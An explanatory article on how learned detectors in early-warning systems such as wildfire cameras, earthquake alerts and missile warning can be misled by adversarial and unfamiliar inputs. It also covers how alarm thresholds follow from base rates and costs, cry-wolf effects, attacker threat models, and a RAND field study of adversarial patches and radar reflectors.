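# Adversarial robustness of machine learning in safety-critical early-warning and detection systems

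## Learned warning systems and the inputs that mislead them

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning model to keep producing correct outputs when someone has altered or arranged its inputs to make it err. Research on it grew out of computer security. In 2004, researchers pointed out that spammers could get past spam filters by adding innocent words to their messages. About ten years later, others found a similar weakness in the neural networks that had recently become the dominant method for image recognition. A change to the pixels too slight for a person to notice could make a network assign a different label.

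An early-warning system is a chain of sensors, software and people meant to report a harmful event soon enough for someone to act on it, so its errors are more serious than a spam filter's. Many of these systems now contain a *learned detector*, a model trained on examples to score an input for the presence of an event or object. To detect smoke, for example, engineers collect images with and without smoke, label them, and run a training procedure that adjusts the model's internal numbers until its scores match the labels. This works even when nobody can state a rule for what smoke looks like, but without a stated rule it is hard to tell from the model how it will score an image unlike the ones in its training data.

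### One signal, from the ridge to the fire engine

ALERTCalifornia is a network of mountain-top cameras that the University of California San Diego runs with CAL FIRE, the state's fire agency. It had 1,211 cameras in 2025, according to Government Technology's *AI Cameras Are Spotting California Wildfires Before Humans Call 911*. Each camera turns a full circle every two minutes, day and night, and takes twelve photographs per rotation. Its range is about 60 miles on a clear day. The camera is the *sensor*, and later stages of the system cannot recover what it fails to capture. Craig Clements, who directs a fire weather laboratory at San José State University, points out that a fire at the bottom of a canyon is out of view.

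The next step is *preprocessing*, in which software turns the raw readings into a form the detector can use. In a camera network, the software may crop or rescale the latest photograph, or align it with an earlier one from the same angle. Alignment matters for detecting smoke because smoke moves. KESQ's *How firefighters are leveraging artificial intelligence technology to detect wildfires* describes software that picks out changes between images, such as a drifting plume.

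The prepared image then goes to the learned detector. When ALERTCalifornia announced the trial of its detector, it described a model that uses the cameras' own large archive to distinguish smoke from other particles in the air. A detector of this type gives each image a score. Suppose the scores run from 0 to 1 and a photograph of a hazy valley gets 0.7. That score is not yet an alarm, and it means a 70% chance of fire only if someone has checked that seven in ten images with that score contain one.

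The system raises an alarm when the score exceeds a set *threshold*. The hazy valley sets off an alarm at a threshold of 0.6 but not at 0.8. A *false alarm* is a report of an event that is not there; Government Technology lists dust storms and clouds among the things that have set off the Californian system. A *miss* is a real event for which the system raises no alarm. Raising the threshold removes some false alarms but causes more misses, and lowering it does the reverse, so the choice of threshold depends on which error does more harm. It also depends on the *base rate*, which is how often the event occurs among the inputs that reach the system, because even an accurate detector may produce mostly false alarms when real events are rare. The share of alarms that are true is the system's *precision*. If forty of the fifty alarms in a week turn out to be dust, precision is 20%, even if the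 detector did well in the laboratory.

Microsoft, whose AI for Good Lab worked on the Californian tool, says that the system compares camera angles and verifies the location of a suspected fire before it sends an alert. These checks are a simple case of *sensor fusion*, which combines readings from several sensors into one judgement. Two cameras with different views can settle whether a grey smudge is a plume on the far ridge or dirt on one lens. They help much less when something affects both at once. Low cloud can hide the same hillside from both, and if they feed the same detector, an odd pattern that fools it in one picture may well fool it in the other. Engineers call this a *common-cause failure*, in which one cause makes several supposedly independent checks fail together.

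The cameras then send the alert to a dispatch centre, where an *operator* verifies it before any crews are sent. CBS News reported an early case in which a camera finished its turn, stopped at an anomaly and zoomed in. Scott Slumpff, a CAL FIRE battalion chief, confirmed from the picture that it was a fire and sent crews, who kept it to an area of ten feet by ten feet. In July 2025, an alert came in at 2:33 a.m. for a fire near Auburn that nobody had phoned in, and the local command centre followed the same routine. An operator is a safeguard only if willing to overrule the machine. *Automation bias* is people's tendency to accept a machine's output despite other evidence, and it tends to grow when the machine is usually right.

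The last person in the chain is the *decision maker*, who acts on the warning. For a small wildfire, the operator and the decision maker may be one person looking at a photograph, and a mistake means a wasted drive. The chain is much longer in missile warning. *Prove It Before You Use It* (Falcone, Cefalu and colleagues, 2023) describes the American arrangement, which dates from the Cold War. Planners assume 30 minutes between a warning and impact, and the launch sequence takes at least five. That leaves at most 25 minutes for detection by satellite and radar, the operator's assessment, the call to the president and the decision. The president hears only a summary of someone's reading of a processed signal.

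### Where learned detectors are in service

Wildfire detection is the easiest case to document because the agency that uses it publishes counts. According to Government Technology, CAL FIRE had 7,553 wildfires in its jurisdiction in 2024. Its AI cameras detected 1,668 of them, including 636 before anyone had called 911. For 2025, a CAL FIRE official quoted in SecurityInfoWatch's *AI camera network expands wildfire detection across California* put the number of detected fires at 3,600, with more than half of the alerts coming before any call, and said that all 21 of the agency's command centres use the system. The two officials may have counted differently. Neither count includes false alarms, so the system's precision can't be calculated from them. The detector did not necessarily miss the other 5,885 fires of 2024, since some will have burned out of the cameras' view, and people in towns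 tend to report fires before a camera detects them.

In weather forecasting, the learned component often comes one step before detection. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts has run a learned global model alongside its physical simulation since February 2025. Such a model predicts pressure, wind and temperature, and a forecaster or a second program then identifies any cyclone or heatwave in the prediction. Errors in the prediction carry over directly into this second step.

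Hospitals use software that scores a patient's risk of sepsis (a runaway response to infection) or sudden decline, based on pulse, blood pressure and laboratory results. The software alerts a nurse or doctor when the score crosses a threshold. Some of the inputs depend on whether a nurse decides to take a measurement or a doctor decides to order a test.

Security systems include programs that scan files for malicious code, monitors that check network traffic for intruders, and walk-through scanners that detect guns and knives at the doors of schools and stadiums. Unlike smoke detectors, these systems routinely face deliberate evasion. A person carrying a knife, for example, has every reason to make it look like an umbrella to the scanner.

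### Missile warning, confirmed and expected

Public discussion of missile warning mixes up equipment in service with equipment that is on order or only imagined. American officials have confirmed mostly conventional data processing in the warning chain itself. In *Sense, Make Sense, Win*, an article from the Space Force's public affairs staff, Sodders describes FORGE, a new ground system that collects infrared readings from several generations of warning satellites and processes them centrally. It will eventually take in ground radar data too, so that operators can match a satellite detection against a radar track. The article describes no learned component. According to Space Operations Command, a warning squadron in Colorado accepted FORGE's mission data processing for operations on 23 September 2025. Sodders expects the system to support the round-the-clock warning mission by early 2027.

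Officials have also confirmed that they want more than this. Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026) reported that in September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon technology office, asked companies for AI software that would fuse live video, satellite imagery, radar and classified reports into alerts with confidence scores. The software should display its results within five seconds of the data's arrival, and preferably within two. The request allows for an analyst who takes part in each decision, an analyst who only supervises, and fully automated workflows. According to the request, existing tools struggle to separate objects that fly close together. Senior officers have made more general statements. GovCIO Media & Research's *Stratcom Commander* reports that the head of US Strategic Command, which is responsible for the nuclear forces,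 argued for AI in sensing and analysis that "preserves human judgment". Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making* reports that senior officers see a key role for AI in the command system of Golden Dome, the planned American missile shield. None of these statements establishes that a learned detector is part of the missile-warning chain today.

Commentators differ about how fast that will change. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, describes the present systems as semi-automated, with human operators interpreting the data. She writes that in 2024 Northrop Grumman was developing learned software for the Space Force to weed out false missile tracks by an object's speed, shape and altitude. She also suggests other uses, such as comparing the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp,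 in an interview for War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026), say that AI in nuclear operations is for now "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to uses in planning, intelligence and office work. The summary of ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a podcast with two former American officials, describes AI as "starting to creep into" nuclear command and early warning. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* cites contracts and commanders' statements as evidence that AI is already moving into systems that predict launches. *Risks of AI-based early warning and decision-making systems in missile defence*, from the German research institute bidt, predicts that faster missiles will force more automation because they leave people less time. Scharre and Depp's account fits the official record best, so arguments about learned missile detectors currently concern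 plans and prototypes much more than equipment in service.

### Adversarial and unfamiliar inputs

An *adversarial input* is one that someone has altered or arranged to make the detector err. The alteration can be digital, as when a malware author pads a program with harmless content until a scanner passes it. It can also be physical. David Danks, a philosopher writing in IEEE Spectrum, recalls the best-known demonstrations, in which an image classifier labelled a turtle a rifle and a few pieces of tape made an automated car run a stop sign. Whether a given attack is a realistic danger depends on the *threat model*, a statement of what an attacker wants, knows and can change. The attacker has full knowledge of the model in a *white-box attack* and no knowledge of it in a *black-box attack*.

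An *out-of-distribution input* is one unlike those in the detector's training data, whether or not anyone intended it to be. The Californian developers had to teach their software not to report steam from the Geysers, a geothermal field in Sonoma County. A white column of steam rising from a wooded hillside looks much like smoke, though nobody intended it to deceive a detector. If the training images contained little or no such steam, the plumes were out-of-distribution when the software first processed images of them.

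A model can pass its tests and still fail on out-of-distribution and adversarial inputs. Engineers usually hold back part of their examples, train on the rest, and report the error rate on the part they held back. That rate estimates how often the model errs on inputs from the same source in the same proportions. It does not apply to out-of-distribution inputs, because training did not constrain the model's scores on them, and those scores can be wrong by any amount. Training may also have rewarded a shortcut that works only within the collection, such as relying on the morning light that happened to fall on most of the smoke photographs. The test misses adversarial inputs because attackers do not choose their inputs at random. For example, a toy detector might multiply each of a million pixel values by either +0.001 or −0.001 and add the results. Random noise that moves every pixel up or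 down by 0.01 mostly cancels out, typically shifting the total by about 0.01. An attacker who moves every pixel by the same 0.01, but always in the direction that raises the total, shifts it by 10, a thousand times as much. Real networks are not simple sums, but they often behave roughly like one over small changes, and a test set of ordinary photographs will practically never contain the one pattern in which all the small changes shift the score in the same direction.

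An input can be both adversarial and out-of-distribution, since the first term means that someone intended it to mislead the model and the second that it differs from the training data. Falcone and colleagues give an example from missile warning. Missile launches are rare, so developers would have to train a warning model largely on simulations, which would be based on intelligence about known weapons. A model that had overfit to Russian and Chinese missiles might then misclassify a new North Korean one. The sensor readings from that missile would be out-of-distribution, and they would also be adversarial if its engineers had chosen the flight path because it would look strange to an American detector. The engineers would not have needed access to the model or its weights, only a fair guess at what its training data lacked.

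Falcone and colleagues open with a fictional sergeant in 2028 whose new software shows him alarms but no longer shows him the raw radar data. When a missile warning appears, he has less than two minutes to report, and he cannot tell whether the warning is real or whether the system has malfunctioned, been hacked or learned from bad data. Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet duty officer, faced a similar problem on 26 September 1983. According to bidt, a Soviet satellite reported five incoming missiles, and the report passed the prescribed checks. Petrov judged it a false alarm, mainly because he thought the Americans were unlikely to attack with only five missiles. He could reach that judgment from strategy alone, without knowing what had gone wrong in the satellite.

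Danks thinks people are a good defence against adversarial inputs when they can look for themselves, because hardly anybody mistakes a turtle for a rifle. But he adds that some sensors now filter their own data and pass on only what seems unusual, so the original image may be gone by the time anyone has doubts. Even if it survives, he says, there may be no time to look at it in a crisis. Human checking therefore suits the dispatcher in California, who has the photograph, much better than the sergeant. Agahi suggests that AI could help by spotting unusual readings from a faulty sensor, and technical failures have caused several nuclear false alarms. This check would be better at catching malfunctions than at catching attackers who keep the readings looking normal.

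Builders who may not know why an input is misleading need defences that work against more than one cause. Some defences change the model. *Adversarial training* teaches it to classify attacked inputs correctly by including them in its training, and *certified robustness* is a proof that no change within a stated limit alters the model's output on a given input. Other defences leave the model unchanged. *Input screening* flags suspect inputs before anyone uses the detector's output, and *abstention* means that the system passes doubtful cases to a person or another instrument without giving a verdict. All of these defences have to withstand an *adaptive attack*, which the attacker designs with knowledge of the defence. Tests against only attackers who did not know about a defence are weak evidence that it works.

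The attacks discussed here manipulate the inputs of a finished detector in use. *Data poisoning* happens earlier, when someone tampers with the training examples so that the detector is faulty from the day it enters service. The attacker may want the detector to make more errors overall, or may plant a *backdoor*, a hidden association that makes the model behave normally unless the input contains a particular mark. To prevent poisoning, a builder has to control where the training data come from and who can edit them, but even a perfectly clean training set doesn't protect against a well-made adversarial input. The distinction blurs when owners regularly retrain an intrusion detector on the traffic it has recorded, as is common, because the detector will sooner or later train on whatever an attacker sent it.

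## Setting the error rates the system may have

Whoever orders a warning system has to state how many false alarms and how many misses are tolerable. A short calculation gives the threshold from the base rate and the harm each type of error causes.

### The threshold that costs least

Suppose that a camera's latest picture shows a fire with probability p. Raising the alarm wastes a trip if there is no fire, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FA, where C_FA is the cost of a false alarm. Staying silent has an expected cost of p × C_miss, where C_miss is the cost of a miss. If correct decisions cost nothing, the alarm is the cheaper choice whenever

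p > C_FA / (C_FA + C_miss).

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the general form of this rule for trained classifiers. If the two errors do equal harm, the system should raise an alarm at any probability above 50%. If a miss does 99 times as much harm as a false alarm, the threshold falls to 1%, and crews will respond to many alarms where there is no fire.

Correct alarms usually do cost something. *The Limits of Earthquake Early Warning Accuracy and Best Alerting Strategy* (Minson, Baltay and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical printing company whose presses jam in strong shaking, at a cost of $1,000. Stopping the presses in time prevents the jam but loses $200 of work. The company loses the $200 after every alert, true or false, so stopping makes sense when the probability of a jam exceeds 200/1,000, or 20%. The formula above gives the same 20% if C_miss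 is the additional $800 that a miss costs compared with a correct alert. Using the full $1,000 would give about 17%, and the error grows as the cost of the response approaches the cost of the damage.

Both versions need a probability, and a learned detector's score often isn't one. Suppose half of the training images showed smoke, and the hazy valley photograph's score of 0.7 was an accurate probability within those images. The odds of smoke would then be 7 to 3. If only one picture in 10,000 from the working cameras shows smoke, the odds shrink by a factor of 9,999 and the probability is about 0.02%, far below a 1% threshold. Dmochowski, Sajda and Parra (2010) show that the base rate and the losses from misses and false alarms affect the best decision only through a single ratio. When a dry season makes fires ten times as common, the threshold on the score should therefore move about as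 far as it would if the loss from each miss had grown tenfold.

### The trade-off curve

Engineers plot the available choices as a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which shows the share of events the detector catches against the share of eventless inputs that set it off, for every possible threshold. The point with the lowest expected loss is where the curve's slope equals (C_FA / C_miss) × (1 − π) / π, with π as the base rate. If one picture in 10,000 shows smoke and a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the slope is about 101. Raising the false-alarm rate by a hundredth of a percentage point is then worthwhile only if it raises the share of fires caught by at least about one percentage point.

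That point lies at the far left of the curve, where false alarms are very rare. People often compare detectors by the area under the whole curve, but most of that area comes from thresholds that nobody would use for a rare event. In *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts*, Ardid, Dempsey and colleagues (2026) compared forecasting models on old seismic records from Bezymianny, a Russian volcano. The model trained on Bezymianny's own records had an area of 0.76, against 0.69 for a model trained on many other volcanoes. Yet the Bezymianny model would have prevented slightly less of the avoidable loss, 35% against 38%. With only five eruptions in the record, that difference may be luck, but a buyer comparing only the areas would not have seen it.

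Minson and colleagues show how steep the trade-off can be even for a system that instantly knows an earthquake's size and position, because the shaking at a given spot still varies by about a factor of two around the best prediction. They simulated ten million Californian earthquakes for a user who suffers damage when ground acceleration exceeds 20% of gravity.

| Alert when the probability of damaging shaking reaches | Damaging earthquakes with an alert | Damaging earthquakes missed | Alerts that are false |
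|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 73% | 27% | 70% |
| 50% | 28% | 72% | 31% |
| 90% | 2% | 98% | 6% |

The 50% threshold misses most damaging earthquakes. Small earthquakes vastly outnumber large ones, so most damaging shaking comes from smaller earthquakes that shake the ground harder than expected. If damage costs a user 100 times as much as protective action, alerts at 50% remove 28% of the preventable loss, while alerts at 5% remove 80%, although 79% of them are false. By the cost rule, the best threshold for this user is even lower, at 1%.

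### A detector that decides once a minute

A detector that makes a decision every minute makes 525,600 of them a year. Suppose that it raises a false alarm once in 100,000 decisions and catches 99% of events, that an event occurs once in ten years, and that each event takes up one decision. The expected results are:

- False alarms: 525,600 / 100,000, or about 5.3 a year.
- True alarms: 0.1 × 0.99, or 0.099 a year.
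- Precision: 0.099 / (0.099 + 5.256), or about 1.8%.

So 53 of every 54 alarms are false, because the event is so rare. The detector is still very good, since an alarm raises the chance that a given minute contains an event from about one in 5.3 million to one in 54.

Overall accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, hides the problem. This detector's accuracy is 99.999%. A broken detector that never raises an alarm is useless, but it is wrong only once in ten years, so its accuracy is 99.99998%. It makes about one-fiftieth as many errors as the working detector.

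Catching more events would barely raise the precision, which would stay below 1.9% even if the system caught every event. To raise it to 50%, the builder would have to cut false alarms to about one in 5.3 million decisions, or add a second check on each alarm that does not fail for the same reasons as the first. But a precision of 1.8% may be good enough, because under the cost rule, responding to every alarm is worthwhile on average if a miss costs more than about 53 times as much as a false alarm. Alarms that barely cross the threshold are less likely to be true than the average alarm, so the builder has to assess them separately before concluding that the threshold is right.

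A rate per decision also means little until it is multiplied by the number of decisions. The 1,211 Californian cameras each take about six photographs a minute. A detector with the same false-alarm rate per photograph would raise some 38,000 false alarms a year on that network, or more than 100 a day. A requirement written as false alarms per year for the whole system is safer. The yearly average can still hide bunching, because a single dust storm might set off a year's worth in one afternoon.

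### Why one threshold does not fit every warning

An earthquake warning gives people only a few seconds to act. As Minson and colleagues point out, nobody has time to approve the alert, so an automatic threshold determines whether it is sent. A person who crouches under a desk can soon get up again, which is a reason to set a very low threshold for the public. An emergency reactor shutdown costs more than $250 million and shortens the reactor's life, so the same alert may not be worth acting on at a nuclear plant. People can also be hurt while taking cover. *The urgency-necessity earthquake alert trade-off* estimates the injuries from responding to needless alerts, using Israeli records of indirect injuries during missile attacks. Real systems also make mistakes that the simulation leaves out. According to USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026), the American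 system sent an alert in December 2025 for a magnitude 5.9 earthquake in Nevada that had not happened.

When a system reports a wildfire, a dispatcher first looks at a photograph, and a fire engine can be called back. An order to evacuate a town needs much better evidence. Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* describes a false alarm in Carnation, a small town in Washington State, where a maintenance crew accidentally set off the dam-failure siren in July 2020. Traffic out of town stopped, and a horse trailer jackknifed across one of the roads. One resident went home to wait for a wave she thought would kill her.

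Closing a volcano to visitors costs less than evacuating a town. For Whakaari, a New Zealand island where an eruption killed 22 people in 2019, Ardid and colleagues assumed that each false alarm would cost $0.5 million and that one in five missed eruptions would cost $20 million. They ran a forecasting model on about a decade of past records and found that acting on its forecasts would have cut costs by 36% compared with never closing the island. At Ontake in Japan, where an eruption killed 63 people in 2014, the model produced 40 false alarms for one eruption, a precision of about 2.4%, which is hardly better than the once-a-minute detector's. Acting on those alarms would still have avoided about 90% of the losses. However, the Ontake result rests on a single eruption, and the calculation assumes that a warning gets everybody out of danger. It also depends on the monetary value assigned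 to a life, and the paper cites official values of $2.7 million in New Zealand and $12.5 million in the United States. Tour operators would pay for most of the closures, though the closures would also protect other people.

A hospital alarm may leave staff minutes or hours to act, so they can respond in steps. Repeating a measurement is easy and does little harm, whereas unneeded antibiotics or an unneeded transfer to intensive care can harm the patient, and the transfer also takes up a bed. *From El Niño forecasts to proportionate public health action* applies the same reasoning to public health, where updating a clinical alert can tolerate more false alarms than reorganising a health service. A financial estimate might miss some of the harms that matter to patients. People interviewed for *Views of People With Psychosis About Algorithm-Based Relapse Prediction and Data Sharing* feared that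 a false prediction of relapse would bring blame or needless restriction, and some thought the stress could cause a real relapse. They worried less if they expected an alert to lead to a conversation with someone they trusted.

American missile warning has two standards. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) summarises the military's 2011 operating instruction, which newer rules may have replaced. For missiles aimed at forces within a region, commanders adopted "assured" warning, which puts speed ahead of certainty and accepts more false reports. Troops can reverse a decision to take shelter if the report is false. For an attack that might lead a president to launch nuclear weapons, the instruction requires "unambiguous" information. A launch in response to a false alarm is irreversible and might kill as many people as a miss. If C_FA equals C_miss, the threshold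 for that response is 50%, and an alarm with a 1.8% chance of being true is far below it.

Information can be ambiguous even when it is labeled unambiguous. The same instruction acknowledges that operators can adjust the rate of anomalous reports but never eliminate it, and Hayes calls reliance on unambiguous information "often misleading if not delusional". It is more realistic to set a separate threshold for each response. Hayes cites Cold War figures showing that officers held routine conferences about many missile displays and evaluation conferences about some, but threat assessment conferences about only six events.

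### Whether false alarms make people stop responding

A false alarm wastes a response and can also make people ignore the next warning. Researchers call this the *cry-wolf effect* and disagree about how large it is. Suppose repeated false alarms reduce the share of people who respond to warnings from 90% to 60%. If the detector catches 99% of events, the chance that a given person gets a warning and acts on it falls from 89% to 59%, even though the detector works as well as before.

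*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) found that American tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where more of the warnings had been false, after allowing for tornado strength and the length of the warning. In experiments from the 1980s described in Nautilus, the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz threatened people with painful shocks and then cancelled them, and each false alarm reduced their trust in the warning. In a later online experiment by Katharina Hembach-Stunden and colleagues, participants received ten seasonal forecasts and could spend points on protection. They spent less when the forecasts often gave false alarms than when the forecasts were more accurate. When the forecasts often missed bad seasons, participants spent more regardless of the forecast, because they no longer believed the reassuring ones.

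Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found no such damage. They surveyed more than 4,000 residents of the south-eastern United States and matched the answers to five years of local warning records. The actual share of tornado warnings that were false in a county did not predict whether people took protective action. People who believed false alarms were common were, if anything, more likely to report sheltering. But the survey relied on self-reported behaviour, and the share of false warnings varied little between counties, so an effect could easily go undetected. The average share was about 87%, and about 30% of respondents lived in counties where every warning had been false. An earlier survey by Joseph Trainor and colleagues, which Lim and colleagues review, did find a link between the actual false-alarm ratio and protective action.

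Sources on both sides of the dispute cite the same experiment, a University of Washington study by LeClerc and Joslyn. PreventionWeb presents it as the first evidence that false alarms contribute to people disregarding weather warnings. Lim and colleagues cite it as evidence against an effect, because lowering the false-alarm ratio did not significantly improve compliance. Both can be right if false alarms do some harm but a modest reduction in them is too small to undo it.

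How people understand a false alarm probably matters as much as how often false alarms occur. Victoria University of Wellington's *As communities face more frequent hazard warnings, we need better systems* (2026) concludes that people generally keep responding if they understand the basis for the warning. Ardid and colleagues point to tsunami warnings, which are often false but still get people to evacuate. UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) also recommends openness, but adds that warnings for hazards with a high false-alarm ratio have become less effective over time. In October 2024, Israel's earthquake warning system sent its first public alert to over a million people after misclassifying a military explosion as an earthquake. Yagoda-Biran, Nof and Zwebner (2026), in *Monitoring public reaction to an unnecessary earthquake early warning alert*, surveyed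 1,043 people soon afterwards and found that most still intended to follow the guidance. Respondents were less forgiving of false earthquake alerts than of false missile alerts. The survey measured attitudes after a single false alert, so it is weak evidence of how people would react to repeated ones.

Carnation had eight false alarms in four years, fewer per year than the once-a-minute detector would produce. The mayor told Nautilus that he drove up to the evacuation site every time and found that nobody else was coming. The town may have lost faith so quickly because the siren first went off on a dry July morning, through a crew's mistake, whereas a tornado warning usually comes with a threatening sky. This is one reporter's account of one town, but it is a good reason not to assume that the survey results apply to every siren.

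Nobody has established how many false alarms a year the public will tolerate. A builder can calculate the threshold twice, once assuming no cry-wolf effect and once assuming a severe one, and see how much it changes. Raising the threshold as a precaution also reduces trust. DPMC (2025), the New Zealand prime minister's department, advises weighing warning fatigue against cases where people believe they should have been warned but were not.

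### Why an attacker undoes the calculation

All the figures so far are averages over ordinary inputs, meaning the weather, traffic or patients that the system normally monitors. About one ordinary input in 100,000 causes a false alarm in the once-a-minute detector. But an attacker who finds one input that sets off the detector, and can present it again, may get a false alarm at every attempt. One a day would raise the yearly total of false alarms from 5 to about 370 and cut the precision from 1.8% to about 0.03%. If the operators then raised the threshold to stop these alarms, they would help any attacker whose real aim was to hide an event.

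The 99% catch rate is no more dependable, because it is an average over events that nobody tried to disguise. A fire doesn't adapt to the detector, but people who carry weapons, break into networks or launch missiles have some control over what the sensor picks up. If they know a disguise that works, the detector may catch almost none of their events even though its measured catch rate is still 99%.

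An unusual input can cause a large error even when nobody means to deceive the system. In October 2024, an explosion in Israel triggered an earthquake alert. Schardong, Kurzon and colleagues report in *Earthquake early-warning alert in Israel due to a 370-ton explosion* that the blast was equivalent to a magnitude 3.6 earthquake. Four seconds after the detonation, the system estimated its magnitude at 5.2, well above the alert threshold of 4.5. A false-alarm rate measured on natural earthquakes would not have predicted this error.

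Attackers choose when to act and can change their methods once they learn how the system responds, so adding the probability of an attack to the cost rule does not solve the problem. Moving the threshold doesn't solve it either, because lowering it makes false alarms easier to force and raising it makes events easier to hide.

The requirement therefore needs a second part, which states the largest tampering the system must withstand. The first part limits the average of error(x) over ordinary inputs x, and the second limits the average of the *largest* error(x + δ) an attacker could cause with a permitted change δ. Under the second part, an input counts as a failure if any permitted change would make the detector err on it.

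The toy detector described earlier shows how different the two numbers can be. An attacker who may change every pixel by 0.01 can shift the detector's total by 10. Under the second part, a smoke-free picture therefore counts as a false alarm if it scores less than 10 below the threshold, and a smoky picture counts as a miss if it scores less than 10 above it. If 30% of the smoke-free pictures are that close to the threshold, the false-alarm rate under attack is 30%, even if the rate on untouched pictures is one in 100,000.

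The limit on the attacker can be a number of sensors instead of a number of pixel units. For a system with three sensors, the requirement might allow six false alarms a year and require the system to detect 99% of events on ordinary inputs. If an attacker controls any one sensor, the system might still have to detect 90% of events and never raise an alarm on that sensor's evidence alone. Proving that a delivered system meets these figures is a separate task.

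No detector could meet an error-rate requirement that set no limit on what an attacker can change. An attacker who can replace the whole image can submit last year's photograph of a real fire, and a detector that learned to ignore that photograph would also ignore real fires. The limit has to come from an estimate of which inputs an attacker can reach and how much of each one they can change.

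## Deciding who could tamper with the inputs

The threat model for a warning system starts with the attacker's aim, which may be to hide a real event, to fabricate one, or to flood the people who review alarms until they stop looking carefully. It then covers what the attacker knows about the detection model and what the attacker can reach and change. This may be the scene in front of the sensor, the sensor itself, the data link that carries its readings, or the stored data from which the detector learns. Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* also includes physical damage to data centres, cables and satellites. Finally, the builder has to estimate how many attempts the attacker gets and what the attacker loses if one fails.

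Three made-up cases show how much the entries can differ.

| | Visitor with a knife at a stadium scanner | Malware author facing a file scanner | State hiding a missile launcher from satellites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Hide the knife | Hide the malicious code | Hide the launcher, or flood analysts with decoys |
| Knowledge of the model | Little beyond the maker's advertising | Possibly a working copy, if the scanner is on sale | Published research, guesswork, perhaps espionage |
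| Point of access | The scene: clothes and bag | The file itself | The scene, perhaps the data link |
| Attempts | One per visit, with a risk of arrest | Almost unlimited, in private | One per satellite pass, often without learning the result |

The number of attempts can matter more than the other entries. If each try independently has a 1% chance of working, an attacker who makes a hundred tries has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The malware author can make those tries at home and release only the version that gets through, but the visitor has to make them at the gate.

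According to Digital Watch's *UK NCSC publishes framework on adversarial attacks against AI systems*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has published a common language for threat models of machine learning, so builders don't have to invent their own.

### RAND's feasibility study of 2022

In 2022, military writers tended to treat adversarial inputs as an obvious danger. Alhajjar (2022) argued in *Adversarial Machine Learning* that a military opponent has the time and ability to construct them. Armies also prefer to send machines into enemy-held territory, where the opponent has the most control over what the sensors pick up.

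In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, tested how much of that danger would remain outside the laboratory. They imagined US forces using aerial cameras, radar images and intercepted communications to search for a valuable asset that an enemy wants to keep hidden. Machine-learning detectors process each source, a fusion program combines the results, and people review the positive detections.

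To measure how much inside knowledge helps an attacker, the team trained a small image classifier on CIFAR-10, a public collection of about 60,000 small images in ten categories. The classifier labelled 73% of unaltered images correctly. The attacker could change every pixel, and computed the changes using either the real model or a home-made substitute.

| What the attacker has | Accuracy under attack |
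|---|---|
| The model itself | 8% |
| Its training data and architecture (the arrangement of its layers) | 10% |
| Its architecture only | 15% |
| Its training data only | 16% |
| None of these | 18% |

Random guessing would give 10%, so the classifier was close to useless in every case, and complete secrecy raised accuracy by only ten percentage points. When Zhang and colleagues blurred the attacker's training pictures to imitate a different camera, accuracy rose only from 18% to 20%. They suspect that the pictures in CIFAR-10 are so uniform that an outsider's substitute model ends up unusually close to the original. They still advise keeping models and training data secret, because each missing piece of information adds to the attacker's work.

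Two defences had serious drawbacks. The team split the training data three ways so that it would have spare models if someone stole the one in use. This produced weaker models, which scored only 10–12% against an attacker without inside knowledge. Scrambling the pixels before classification made the attacks much less effective but cut the model's ordinary accuracy by 20%.

For the field test, the team used *patches*, printed patterns computed to distract a detector. They attached patches to a Jeep, placed others along its route, and filmed it by drone from as high as 400 feet. The attacker had full knowledge of all three detectors. When the team inserted the patches digitally, detection fell to nearly zero. In the desert, a detector might mistake the patched Jeep for two objects at 100 feet, but above roughly that height the camera could no longer resolve the pattern and the effect disappeared.

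The 100-foot limit depends on the camera and the size of the patch. With the same camera, a patch would have to be a hundred times as wide to look the same from 10,000 feet. Zhang and colleagues estimate that hiding something from a distant surveillance aircraft would take patches at least the size of football fields, which is too large for a moving vehicle. A better lens would make both the pattern and the vehicle visible again. The detectors were also unreliable even without the patch, and one often labelled the Jeep a building.

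Synthetic aperture radar builds an image from echoes collected along an aircraft's path. A *corner reflector*, a cheap three-sided metal shape, shows up in the image as a bright spot. In a simulation, the team added the computed reflection of a one-foot reflector to the vehicles in composite radar images. The detector's mean average precision, which measures how well it finds and correctly names objects, fell from 57% to 32%. Reflectors placed at random had no effect. After the team retrained the detector on vehicles with reflectors, the score returned to 56%.

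Zhang and colleagues concluded that reflectors are a poor way to hide, especially since bright spots attract attention. However, the team tested the retrained detector only against reflectors at the centre of a vehicle, none of them large enough to cover it completely. Retraining also requires someone to notice the attack, and the team acknowledges that a successful hiding attack is designed to go unnoticed. If the event a detector is meant to catch happens once in ten years, an attacker may need the trick to work only once.

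The test on intercepted speech is a good argument for including crude methods in a threat model. A program identified Mandarin speakers with 82% accuracy. A sophisticated attack that listeners could hardly hear reduced this to 70%, adding static reduced it to 56%, and lowering the sampling rate of the recordings reduced it to 32%. The comparison is a little unfair, because researchers had designed the sophisticated attack to fool transcription programs, which it could do every time if the attacker fed in the recording directly. It failed when the team played the recording into a microphone and sent it by radio.

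Zhang and colleagues expected sensor fusion to make hiding much harder, since a printed patch doesn't affect radar. But they warned against a simple majority vote among the sensors, citing an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Nobody had attacked the car, yet two of its three sensor systems failed to detect her correctly. In the last 5.6 seconds before the crash, the software changed its classification of her at least six times, and each change erased the record of her movements. They recommended fusion software that keeps track of an object even when its label changes.

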